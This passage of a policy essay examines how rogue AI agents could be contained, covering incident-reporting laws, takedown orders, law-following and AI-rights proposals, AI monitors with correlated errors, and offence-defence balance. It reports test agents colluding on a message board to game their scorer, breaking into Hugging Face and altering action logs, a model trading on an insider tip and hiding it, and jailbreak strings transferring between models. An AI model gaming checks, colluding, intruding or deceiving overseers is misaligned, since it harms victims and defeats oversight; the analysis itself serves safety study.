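| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Doubtful |

SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident". A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one event. A model that deceives its developer to get round its controls can also qualify, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that read some program files on a statistics server fell far short of all these criteria.

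The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Medicare agent ran on an internal model, the server was in Australia, and the known harm was slight, so OpenAI would have had several reasons to think the duty did not apply.

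If all these thresholds had been low enough, reports would have been due by 15 August in New York, 17 August under the EU code and 27 August in California, counting from 12 August. All three dates are before 10 September. But the deadlines would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach, because each period starts when the company learns of the incident. The reports would also have gone to officials in Sacramento, New York or Brussels, who would have had to pass the warning on to Canberra. A duty to tell the victim directly would have been more useful.

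Australia may yet create a duty to report AI incidents. The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among the recommendations, although the recommendation is only to "consider" it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and is considering obligations that include rapid notification, according to Bot Mutiny.

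The review also recommended considering protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. This could matter as much as the deadline, because a developer that reads billions of old test runs is looking for evidence against itself. If every discovery brings a lawsuit, the developer has a reason to look less carefully.

### Orders to stop

The quickest way to stop an agent usually doesn't require a court. A developer can shut down its own model, and a host can suspend a customer who breaks its terms. Victims can lock the agent out of their own machines, though they generally may not break into anyone else's to do so. Legal authority matters when the agent is running on computers whose owners can't or won't act.

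Courts can sometimes authorise the removal of harmful software from computers whose owners haven't acted. In early 2021, hackers broke into thousands of email servers running Microsoft Exchange and left programs on them that let them return. Many owners did nothing. The FBI got a court's permission to enter hundreds of these computers in the United States and delete the programs remotely, without asking the owners first. The deletions worked, but the Justice Department announced the operation on 13 April, six weeks after Microsoft had made the attacks public. The FBI also left the owners to fix the security holes that had let the hackers in.

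The process is much slower across borders. A US presidential review group found in 2013 that foreign governments' formal requests for evidence took about ten months on average. Police can cooperate faster in emergencies, but an agent with stolen passwords could move between countries in seconds.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to order a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. Such an order would deal with a fault present in every copy of a model much better than tracking down instances one by one, but it would do nothing about an agent running on a stolen copy, whose operator would ignore the order.

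### Agents built to obey the law

All these measures leave the agent itself indifferent to the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The agents would otherwise serve their users loyally.

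O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about an agent that obeys a boss who wants to break the law. Human officials and employees sometimes refuse to carry out a crime, partly because they could go to prison for it, and an agent that did whatever it was told would remove that check. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties directly on agents, without necessarily giving them any rights. Earlier scholars had imagined translating a few rules into computer code, but modern language models can read statutes and court decisions, so O'Keefe and colleagues think an agent could work out for itself whether an action would be illegal.

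An agent that understands the law may still break it. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4, then a leading model, play a stock trader under pressure to improve its results. After its manager said the company disapproved of insider trading, they gave it an illegal insider tip. In most runs it traded on the tip anyway, and it usually hid the reason from the manager. More recently, the agents of 2026 also went onto the internet against rules they had been given. Training an agent to obey the law could fail in the same way.

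The proposal has other weaknesses. Laws conflict between countries, some are unjust, and many depend on what a person knew or intended. An agent could also obey every law and do great harm through loopholes like those Schneier describes. But hacking, theft and fraud are illegal almost everywhere, and an agent that reliably avoided just those crimes would have stayed out of the Medicare server. Law-following is probably best seen as one more safeguard inside the model, with the advantage that legislatures have already debated and written the rules.

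### Giving AI systems something to lose

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein take almost the opposite approach in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They propose that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, as corporations already can. Their argument is based on human safety and does not rely on the welfare of AI systems.

Salib and Goldstein consider future AI systems that match humans and pursue long-term goals of their own. Humans would want to switch off or retrain a system whose goals they disliked, and the system would want to prevent that. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by attacking even though both would prefer peace. With made-up numbers, each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever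 the other does, so both attack and get 1 each instead of 3.

Trade could change this. Suppose peace lets the two sides do business, and future deals are worth another 4 to each. Peace is then worth 7 to each, more than the 5 an attacker could seize. Property and contract rights make such deals possible, because nobody will work for payment that the other party can take back. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to suffer needless harm would achieve little by comparison, since it would give the AI nothing to trade.

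The peace would be fragile. A side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, because it then gets 1 instead of nothing, so peace depends on each side trusting the other. And if the AI could gain 20 by attacking, trade worth 4 would not deter it.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops that last point. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, accept that several powerful AIs might want property rights among themselves, but see no reason why those rights would include humans. Other AIs might not see an AI that robbed humans as a thief, just as a farmer's neighbours don't see him as a thief for taking a hen's eggs. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds before making a deal, which humans could not do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare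 human legal control over such systems to a city whose laws put mice in charge of the people. They say the arrangement would collapse, though they can't say when.

This is a strong reply for AIs far more capable than humans, but it doesn't apply to the agents of 2026, which depend on computers that people own and can switch off. Salib and Goldstein's proposal has a different problem with these agents, which is that an instance working on one task has little use for savings. If it causes harm through an incoherent lapse, as Hägele and colleagues expect will be common, it isn't weighing up what it might lose. Property would also give agents money, and their lack of resources is one reason to expect the damage to stay limited. The proposal seems best suited to a period between today's agents and AIs far more capable than humans, when AI systems have lasting goals and humans still have something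 those systems want.

Hadfield has suggested that agents might need to hold assets for a different reason, so that a victim could sue the agent and collect. That would not require the agent to care about its money, and requiring its owner to carry insurance could serve the same purpose.

### Slow law and losses that money can't repair

A court is very unlikely to stop an agent during its first day. The agents at Hugging Face gained administrator-level access within hours. News of the attorneys general's letter appeared 24 days after the first leak on 11 July, the Senate inquiry followed after 61 days, and the first lawsuit after 80. In *Morris*, more than two years passed between the program's release and the appeal court's ruling. The law can still change how carefully developers run the next test, and give hosts and police powers they can use without waiting for a trial.

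Compensation can be worthwhile even when it comes late. A company that has paid to rebuild its servers is nearly as well off if it is reimbursed two years later with interest. But money can't make stolen medical records secret again or bring back the dead. Victims also can't collect more than the defendant and its insurers have, so a developer worth $10 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $10 billion one.

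The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) has proposed making developers pay for such risks before a disaster happens. When an agent causes a small harm that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. Suppose an incident cost its victim $1 million but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing society $100 billion instead. The expected cost of the larger loss is $10 million, so the developer would pay $11 million in all. This would give developers a reason to prevent disasters whose damages they could never afford.

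Judges would have to estimate the probability of something that did not happen, and experts' estimates of such probabilities differ by factors of a thousand or more. The scheme also works only if near misses reach a court. Hugging Face, the best-documented victim of 2026, is not a party to the lawsuit over the break-in it suffered.

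## Would other AI systems stop a misbehaving one?

A rogue agent can take over a company's servers in a night, long before a lawsuit that can take months to begin. Courts and human staff are too slow to police such an agent, so many optimists expect other AI systems, which can work at its speed, to do it.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the best-known version of this claim in a 2024 interview with TIME. If someone built a badly behaved AI, by accident or on purpose, he expected "smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as societies use police and armies. He called this "my good AI against your bad AI". He was defending Meta's practice of publishing its models for anyone to download. He thought openness would speed up progress, which would keep people with bad intentions behind.

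The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which good AIs wouldn't have if anyone could download a powerful model. LeCun answered that American police keep a legal monopoly even though many private citizens own very powerful weapons. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, since he also called guns a much bigger danger to American lives than AI. Publishing a model also gives it to attackers and defenders at the same time, so publication alone doesn't put defenders ahead.

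The science-fiction writer David Brin relies on rivalry more than on superior strength to restrain AI systems. Brin (2026) argues that societies restrain powerful people through competition, for example between lawyers, businesses or scientists, and that AI systems might likewise "hold each other accountable". *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023) sets out what this would require. The most capable AIs would have to be separate individuals, because they would not be rivals if one corporation or government controlled them all. They would need rewards, such as extra computer memory, for exposing one another's faults. Those that grew while behaving well could reproduce by splitting into smaller entities, which would keep the competition fair, though Brin accepts that some AIs will cheat.

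The Foresight Institute mentions a reply from the writer Michael Anissimov, who found Brin "somewhat anthropomorphic". Lawyers expose each other's errors because they want to win cases and keep their reputations, but an AI system may have neither motive.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives the most detailed version of this argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April of that year. In its darker ending, the leading AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the scenario gives this AI enormous powers but leaves everyone else's defences almost unchanged, even though scientists in the scenario cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if technology advanced that quickly, defenders would also have far better tools.

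For any of these writers to be right about a rogue agent, four conditions have to hold:

- Some defenders have AI systems able to notice what the agent is doing and counter it.
- Those systems have permission to act, both from their owners and under the law.
- They don't share the agent's faults or one another's blind spots.
- A system that notices misconduct reports it or stops it, and doesn't ignore it or join in.

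### How far behind a defender can be

Buterin's case is strongest on software. An AI that finds security holes would be very dangerous if only attackers had it. If everyone has it, a developer can run it on a new program before release and fix whatever it finds, so an attacker who later runs the same tool finds little. Buterin expects some flaws to survive, either because people's intentions are hard to specify or because companies prefer new features to secure ones. He doesn't think either reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. He admits that he is more optimistic than most cybersecurity experts.

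Much of the rest of Buterin's defence doesn't involve one AI confronting another. Against engineered diseases, he proposes cleaner indoor air, devices that detect an infection within hours, and treatments that strengthen the immune system. He guesses that these could cut transmission by factors of about 4, 3 and 1.5, or 18 in total. Multiplying the factors assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. Someone with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would reduce that to one or fewer, and outbreaks would die out. Buterin also proposes giving people AI assistants loyal to them, so that anyone facing a highly persuasive AI would have an adviser only slightly less capable than that AI.

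Buterin sets three preconditions for defence: local authorities must control their own physical defences, the leading AI must be unable to hack all of them at once, and it must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to prepare. He says defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, so he wants AI capabilities to spread widely. He also wants superintelligence to arrive more slowly.

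In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) accepted that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could prepare defences against any particular attack. He doubted that such a company would exist, because he thought even a six-month lead was probably too big and expected making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied in the discussion that six months seemed fine, because building factories and other physical infrastructure takes years. Whether a six-month lead is too big depends on how the leading AI would attack, since building an army of robots may take much longer than breaking into computers.

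Kokotajlo also conceded that it is "maybe OK" if less powerful AIs are misaligned, provided the most powerful ones are not. A lone agent built on a widely sold model would face defenders who could rent thousands of copies of that model, or a better one. This makes the first condition much easier to meet than in Buterin's debate. It is harder to meet if the agent runs on a model its developer hasn't released, as most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

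A capable model can also make a defence technically possible without anyone building it until after the harm. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of delusions that chatbots have encouraged. He asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead where he could find an AI that talks people out of such delusions, and why nobody built one beforehand.

### Power that people may not grant

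The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to protect the world from bad ones. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.

One of his reasons is that attack may be easier than defence, though how much easier varies by field. Some defences, such as payment limits, work even when the attacker is more capable than the defender. Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that cybersecurity experts think familiar controls and policy choices can largely contain the risks from language models. If they are right, defenders need AI mainly to apply those controls faster and in more places.

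Byrnes also doubts that people would trust a good AGI with enough power to stop a bad one. Granting only very narrow powers would partly address this. A monitor that can only suspend an account and call a human can't do much harm, so its owner needs to trust it much less than an AI allowed to hunt rogue agents across the internet. But even a monitor this limited can be disruptive. If it checks a million actions a day and wrongly suspends one in 10,000, it would interrupt legitimate work a hundred times a day. Its owner would be tempted to make it less sensitive, or to let it send alerts without suspending anything. Either change could let a rogue agent do more before a person responded.

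His next concern is that defenders have limited resources. Society has vastly more money and computing power than a single instance, but defenders have to spread them over every possible target, while the agent can pick a weak one. A small clinic, for example, probably can't run AI monitors around the clock as a bank can. Subsidies could narrow this gap. In September, OpenAI offered cyber defenders $1 billion in credits for its AI services (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*).

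Byrnes concluded that only extreme measures might work, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that humans could no longer correct. He thought people were unlikely to adopt such measures, and that imperfect versions of them could be disastrous. His conclusion is hard to dismiss for AGIs that can copy themselves and outthink everyone, but it is much less persuasive for an agent on a rented server, which the server's owner can switch off.

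A defending AI that obeys the law is also limited in how it can respond. A security company's AI must follow the same laws as the company's staff, so it generally may not break into a stranger's computer to delete a rogue agent. A military AI could act abroad, but another government might treat that as an attack. The rogue agent, meanwhile, can steal passwords and computing power wherever it finds them. If it breaks no law, the police may have no grounds to stop it.

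Acting lawfully also helps defenders. They can ask a hosting company to shut down a server, a bank to freeze an account, or another victim to share what it knows, and people have good reason to cooperate. But this help depends on how quickly people answer requests, and they can be slow at a weekend, as the theft from Bangladesh Bank showed.

### AI on both sides at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best available test, because the company used AI both to detect the intruders and to analyse their log afterwards. Hugging Face says its analysis agents reconstructed the timeline and listed the passwords and keys the intruders had touched, working as fast as the attackers had.

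That comparison holds for the investigation but not for the defence. AI clearly helped staff understand the attack and may well have detected it earlier than people would have, but it didn't stop the agents from gaining administrator-level access over the weekend, before anyone responded.

The commercial models refused to help because the work meant submitting many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log on Hugging Face's own computers.

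Hugging Face complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while its own investigation was blocked. It didn't yet know that the attackers were OpenAI's models, running with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, and says it isn't arguing against safety measures on commercial models. It stands to benefit from this advice because its business is distributing open models, but the refusals did happen.

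The Hugging Face case is encouraging about the first condition. GLM-5.2 was probably less capable than OpenAI's internal research model, but it could still reconstruct what that model had done. That may be because reading a log takes less skill than breaking in. Stopping an attack in progress could be harder, and the case doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 could have done it.

Defenders also can't assume that open models will always be available. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was considering banning them. A ban might deprive some attackers of a tool, but it would have taken away the model Hugging Face fell back on without hindering OpenAI's agents.

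### Access for defenders before and after July

AI companies had started giving defenders special access before the attack. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, approved security specialists get fewer automatic refusals. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a model specialised for security work. In June, OpenAI began letting approved security vendors build the less restricted GPT-5.5 into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Many small organisations, such as hospitals, could then benefit through their security suppliers without applying for access themselves.

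The US government also affects who gets access to new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported in late June that the administration had approved the release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", two weeks after effectively banning the model. The administration also had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers. The next month, GPT-5.6 Sol took a small part in the attack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI, where restrictions on customers made no difference.

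After the attack, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, according to The Record. That should help with the next incident. These schemes will help most if organisations join in advance, because a company that applies only after it finds an intruder may have to wait for approval while the intruder is still active.

Membership doesn't remove every refusal. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a late-July article from a Ukrainian news site, describes complaints from specialists whom OpenAI or Anthropic had already verified. They said the same request might get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next, and a refusal on a third. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says in the article that this matters because defenders often have to build a working attack to find out whether a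 flaw is dangerous and whether their fix works. A request to build one looks much the same whoever sends it.

Another security executive told InternetUA that the refusals push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open models such as the GLM family. A month later, Bianco (2026) was still warning, in *The safety penalty* on the blog of Cisco's security research group, that increasingly restrictive models were hampering teams during incidents. Providers have widened access considerably, but defenders who need help urgently still can't be sure of getting it.

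If a provider lifted its filters on attack code for anyone who claimed to be a defender, criminals and rogue agents would make the same claim. Verifying customers is a sensible compromise, though an agent that steals a verified customer's account would gain the customer's privileges.

### What the other agents did

Brin's idea depends on AIs exposing each other's faults. The agents in OpenAI's tests had many chances to do this, because they could read each other's messages about cheating. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 50 had posted within a few hours of the first message.

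The remaining 500 or so agents didn't join the attack, but they were also using the board to cheat, so they can't be assumed to have abstained on principle. Some may have refused to attack an outside company, while others may have run out of time or preferred another way of fooling the scorer. METR's summary gives no figures for agents that declined on principle or considered telling a human. The known warnings at OpenAI came from staff, security tools and a server outage.

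Some agents even gave up their own chance of success to help the others break the rules, though they all had separate tasks. The agents had set traps that would reveal how the automated scorer worked, but one of them had to end its run and submit an answer to trigger the traps. METR describes "sacrificial" agents that did so for the benefit of what they called the "collective".

This is evidence that copies of a model won't reliably police each other without being told to. It is a poor test of Brin's proposal, though, because his conditions were absent. The agents were not separate individuals in his sense, since most ran on a single research model and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Nobody had offered them a reward for reporting misconduct, and it isn't clear that they had an easy way to report it. METR's transcripts also came from one week and concentrated on the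 attack and the cheating, so we can't tell from them how often agents behave well elsewhere.

Other models have reported wrongdoing, at least by humans. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes tests in which the model had command-line access and instructions to take initiative. When it discovered serious misconduct by its users, it frequently took drastic action, such as locking them out of systems or emailing the press and the police. Anthropic warned that the model could do this mistakenly if its information was incomplete or misleading. A model that readily reports other agents would have the same problem, and a rogue agent could exploit it by planting false evidence against its monitor.

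Researchers disagree about whether far more capable AIs would benefit from informing on each other. Lukas Finnveden, in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, argued that several misaligned superintelligences with no aligned rival would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson answered that only one of them would need to side with humans to expose all the others. Humans could openly offer it a deal and back the offer with legal institutions, whereas AIs plotting to break the law would find it harder to trust each other's promises.

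Finnveden thought it less than 50% likely that humans would make a generous enough offer, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. He also thought that people would eventually be unable to judge which AI's accusations were true. Thane Ruthenis argued that humans could neither enforce a deal with a superintelligence nor check that it was genuine.

For today's agents, judging an accusation is much easier. An investigator can compare an agent's report with server logs, as long as the accused agent can't alter them. METR found that the agents had changed some action logs but had not managed to change the original record behind its transcripts. A developer could therefore try Brin's rewards now, giving agents extra computing time for reports the logs confirm and nothing for reports they contradict. The developer would also have to make sure agents don't stage misconduct to collect the reward.

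### Models that make the same mistakes

Using many AI monitors helps much less if they all miss the same attacks. Suppose each of two monitors misses a share *m* of attacks, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Then

share that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both. The second monitor then catches 45% of the attacks that the first missed, instead of 90%.

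Nobody has published a good estimate of this correlation for monitors watching real rogue agents, but researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a task matching CVs to jobs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The questions had four options, so models picking wrong answers at random would have agreed a third of the time.

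Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to make more similar mistakes. This supports the usual advice to choose a monitor from a different developer. But they also found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed, so the best monitors may also be the ones whose mistakes overlap most.

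Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure. Two accurate models will often agree because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The remaining similarity increased as models became more capable. When models graded other models' answers, they favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. An AI supervisor with this bias would be most lenient towards agents that make the same mistakes it does, which are the agents it is least able to correct.

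Some of the measured overlap may come from faulty tests. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in a widely used test contained errors, such as a wrong answer in the key. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are recorded as sharing a mistake. This affects the best models most, because they make few real mistakes and the false ones are a larger share of their total. Faulty tests could explain part of the trend towards greater similarity, though probably not all of it.

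Multiple-choice questions also aren't much like security monitoring. Two models that confuse the same historical dates might notice different things in a server log. But a rogue agent might deliberately exploit weaknesses that models share, which exam questions aren't designed to do. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety training, then tried the strings on commercial models they had not used in the search. The attack succeeded 66% of the time against Google's PaLM 2 but about 2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude 2. Several companies' models can share a weakness that is almost absent from another company's model.

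Faults can also pass from one model to another through training. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, argued in reply to Buterin that even hundreds of AI companies might not provide real diversity, because they would train their models with similar methods and data. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers that didn't mention the trait. A second model trained on those numbers acquired the trait too. Harmful tendencies could spread the same way, but the effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting points.

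A defender should therefore prefer a monitor built on a different base model from the agent it watches, and test both on the same attacks to see whether they fail on the same ones. A company can do this for agents it deploys itself, but it is harder with an intruder. Hugging Face could not have done it in July because it did not know which model was attacking.

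## When is attack easier than defence?

A defender whose AI is as good as the attacker's can still lose if the task favours attack. The argument for containment fails where attack is so much easier than defence that one agent can do great harm by itself.

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to do harm compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. The idea comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an invader needs forces costing $3 million to beat defending forces costing $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 and the defender has the advantage. A rogue agent would use computing time and stolen money, while its opponents would pay for staff and equipment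 and give up some convenience.

Critics object that scholars can't agree on a definition of the offence-defence balance and that nobody can measure it. The second objection still applies to AI, since nobody has a reliable figure for the balance in cyberattacks as a whole. Such a figure might not mean much anyway. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) defines a balance only for a particular aim, form of conflict and set of opponents. For example, hacking into some company somewhere is much easier than using hacking to steal $1 billion from a particular bank and keep it.

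### Many openings and many stages

Suppose an intruder has 100 possible ways into a company, such as employees who might open a harmful file, and each has an independent 1% chance of working. The intruder needs only one to work. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the intruder has about a 63% chance of getting in.

Now suppose a theft has five stages and the thief has a 60% chance at each. The thief must succeed at every stage, so the theft has about an 8% chance of success (0.6⁵). The thief's chance at each stage is far higher than the intruder's chance at each opening, but the thief is much less likely to succeed overall.

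The company would have to make every opening about 20 times more secure to cut the intruder's chance of getting in from 63% to 5%. If it overlooked ten of them, the intruder would still get in about 14% of the time. A bank facing the five-stage theft can concentrate on whichever stage is easiest to protect. Reducing the thief's chance at that stage from 60% to 6% cuts the chance of a successful theft to 0.8%.

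Long sequences give much less protection against a very capable attacker. If the thief's chance at each stage rises from 60% to 90%, the theft succeeds 59% of the time instead of 8%. The same proportional improvement at the openings, from 1% to 1.5%, raises the intruder's chance only from 63% to 78%. The good record of such defences against human criminals may therefore be weak evidence that they would stop agents that are better at every stage.

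Retries help the attacker too. An attacker who tries the five-stage theft ten times has about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. Software can easily make ten attempts, unless a failed one sets off an alarm that ends the attack. At Hugging Face, most of the agents' actions failed, but the agents carried on.

These calculations assume that success at one stage doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. An administrator's password can get an attacker through several stages at once, which may turn a five-stage theft into a two-stage one.

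Looking for any organisation with weak security is like the case with 100 openings. The agent researching Australian medical spending, for example, failed to get into one institution but got into another. The Bangladesh Bank theft was closer to the case with five stages, because the thieves needed a working login, correctly formatted orders, a way past the Fed's checks, accounts to receive the money and time to move it on. Attacking Ukraine's grid also took several steps, and field crews restored the power within hours.

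Many attacks can start at any of a large number of openings but then have to pass through a series of stages. A large company can't make every employee immune to deceptive emails, but it can put more stages between an employee's computer and anything valuable. Maersk had too few stages, so one infected computer in Ukraine was enough to cripple its terminals around the world.

### What happens when both sides spend more

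AI makes searching for software flaws easier for both attackers and defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that when both sides increase their efforts, attackers often gain at first and defenders later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a wall along a border. Half a wall achieves little because an invader can go round it, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful. France fortified part of its eastern border before the Second World War but didn't extend the line along Belgium, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded. They think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

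Their model of software works in a similar way. A program contains *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defenders find *D*. The defenders fix what they find, so the attacker can use only the flaws they missed. Until one side has found everything, the attacker can expect to hold

usable flaws = A × (1 − D/N)

With 100 flaws, the model gives these results:

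| Flaws the defenders find | Usable flaws for an attacker who searches equally hard | Effort the attacker needs to expect one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |

The right-hand column matters most for a lone agent, which may need only one flaw. When the defenders have found half the flaws, they have put in 25 times as much effort as the attacker needs. By the time they have found 99, the attacker has to search as hard as they did. A single instance with little computing power would struggle to search that hard, but defenders would get little of this benefit until they had found almost all the flaws.

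Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- A fully defended point holds.
- With enough spending, defenders can fully defend every point.
- At lower spending, some points have gaps that an attacker can exploit.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it gets through somewhere, and fails if every point holds.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time. On average, 2 of 10 missiles get through, or 20 of 100. If both sides keep adding missiles at the same rate, more of the attacker's missiles get through, because the ship can't completely surround itself with interceptors.

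The software model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find. If he is right, fixing those flaws takes little away from attackers, and more searching by both sides strongly favours attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives a similar result at low levels of effort. If defenders find only 10 flaws in 100, the attacker can still use 90% of what he finds. A 2017 RAND study of secret flaws gave Rescorla some support, estimating that outsiders discovered only about 6% of a stockpile within a year.

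AI may weaken Rescorla's argument, because people who search with similar models may find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculated that more overlap would favour defenders, and by late 2026 there were signs that overlap was increasing. Anthropic used to give software maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before the details could become public. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) that Anthropic made the change because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. Overlap helps defenders only if they fix the flaw before an attacker who also finds it can use it.

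Another criticism is that defenders who find a flaw must still write and install a fix. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson modelled several kinds of progress and found that better discovery of flaws could help attackers more than defenders. They also found that automating the writing of attacks would help attackers more than automating the writing of fixes would help defenders. Installing fixes faster, however, could matter more than either.

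### The flood of software flaws in 2026

By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year in CVE, the main public catalogue (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

Attackers have exploited a steady share of published flaws, about 1.4%, so when the total doubled, the number exploited also doubled, from roughly 700 to 1,400. Google found a similar increase of almost 100% in the number of exploitations, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a more cautious count, a list of flaws that it has confirmed in attacks. Additions to that list rose 37% in a year while published flaws rose 105%, according to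 Hinton (2026) in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

None of these measures shows exploitation growing faster than discovery. So far, AI seems to have helped the people who look for flaws at least as much as the people who exploit them. A VulnCheck researcher had reached a similar conclusion by July, when attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws that AI had discovered (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

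System owners can't fix every flaw at once. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) advises them to decide which to fix first by considering evidence of exploitation, how exposed the system is and how much the business depends on it, as well as the flaw's severity score. This advice is sensible against criminals, who tend to reuse attacks that work. But a capable agent could write its own attack for a flaw that nobody had exploited before, and the owner would then have no evidence of exploitation to act on.

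A well-funded defender can fix many flaws before attackers exploit them. Microsoft used to publish about 100 flaws a month. It published 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to Talos, Cisco's security research group. Attackers had exploited only one of the October flaws by the time Microsoft released the fixes. Software companies have the advantage of searching for flaws first, as Buterin argued, and they also have the source code.

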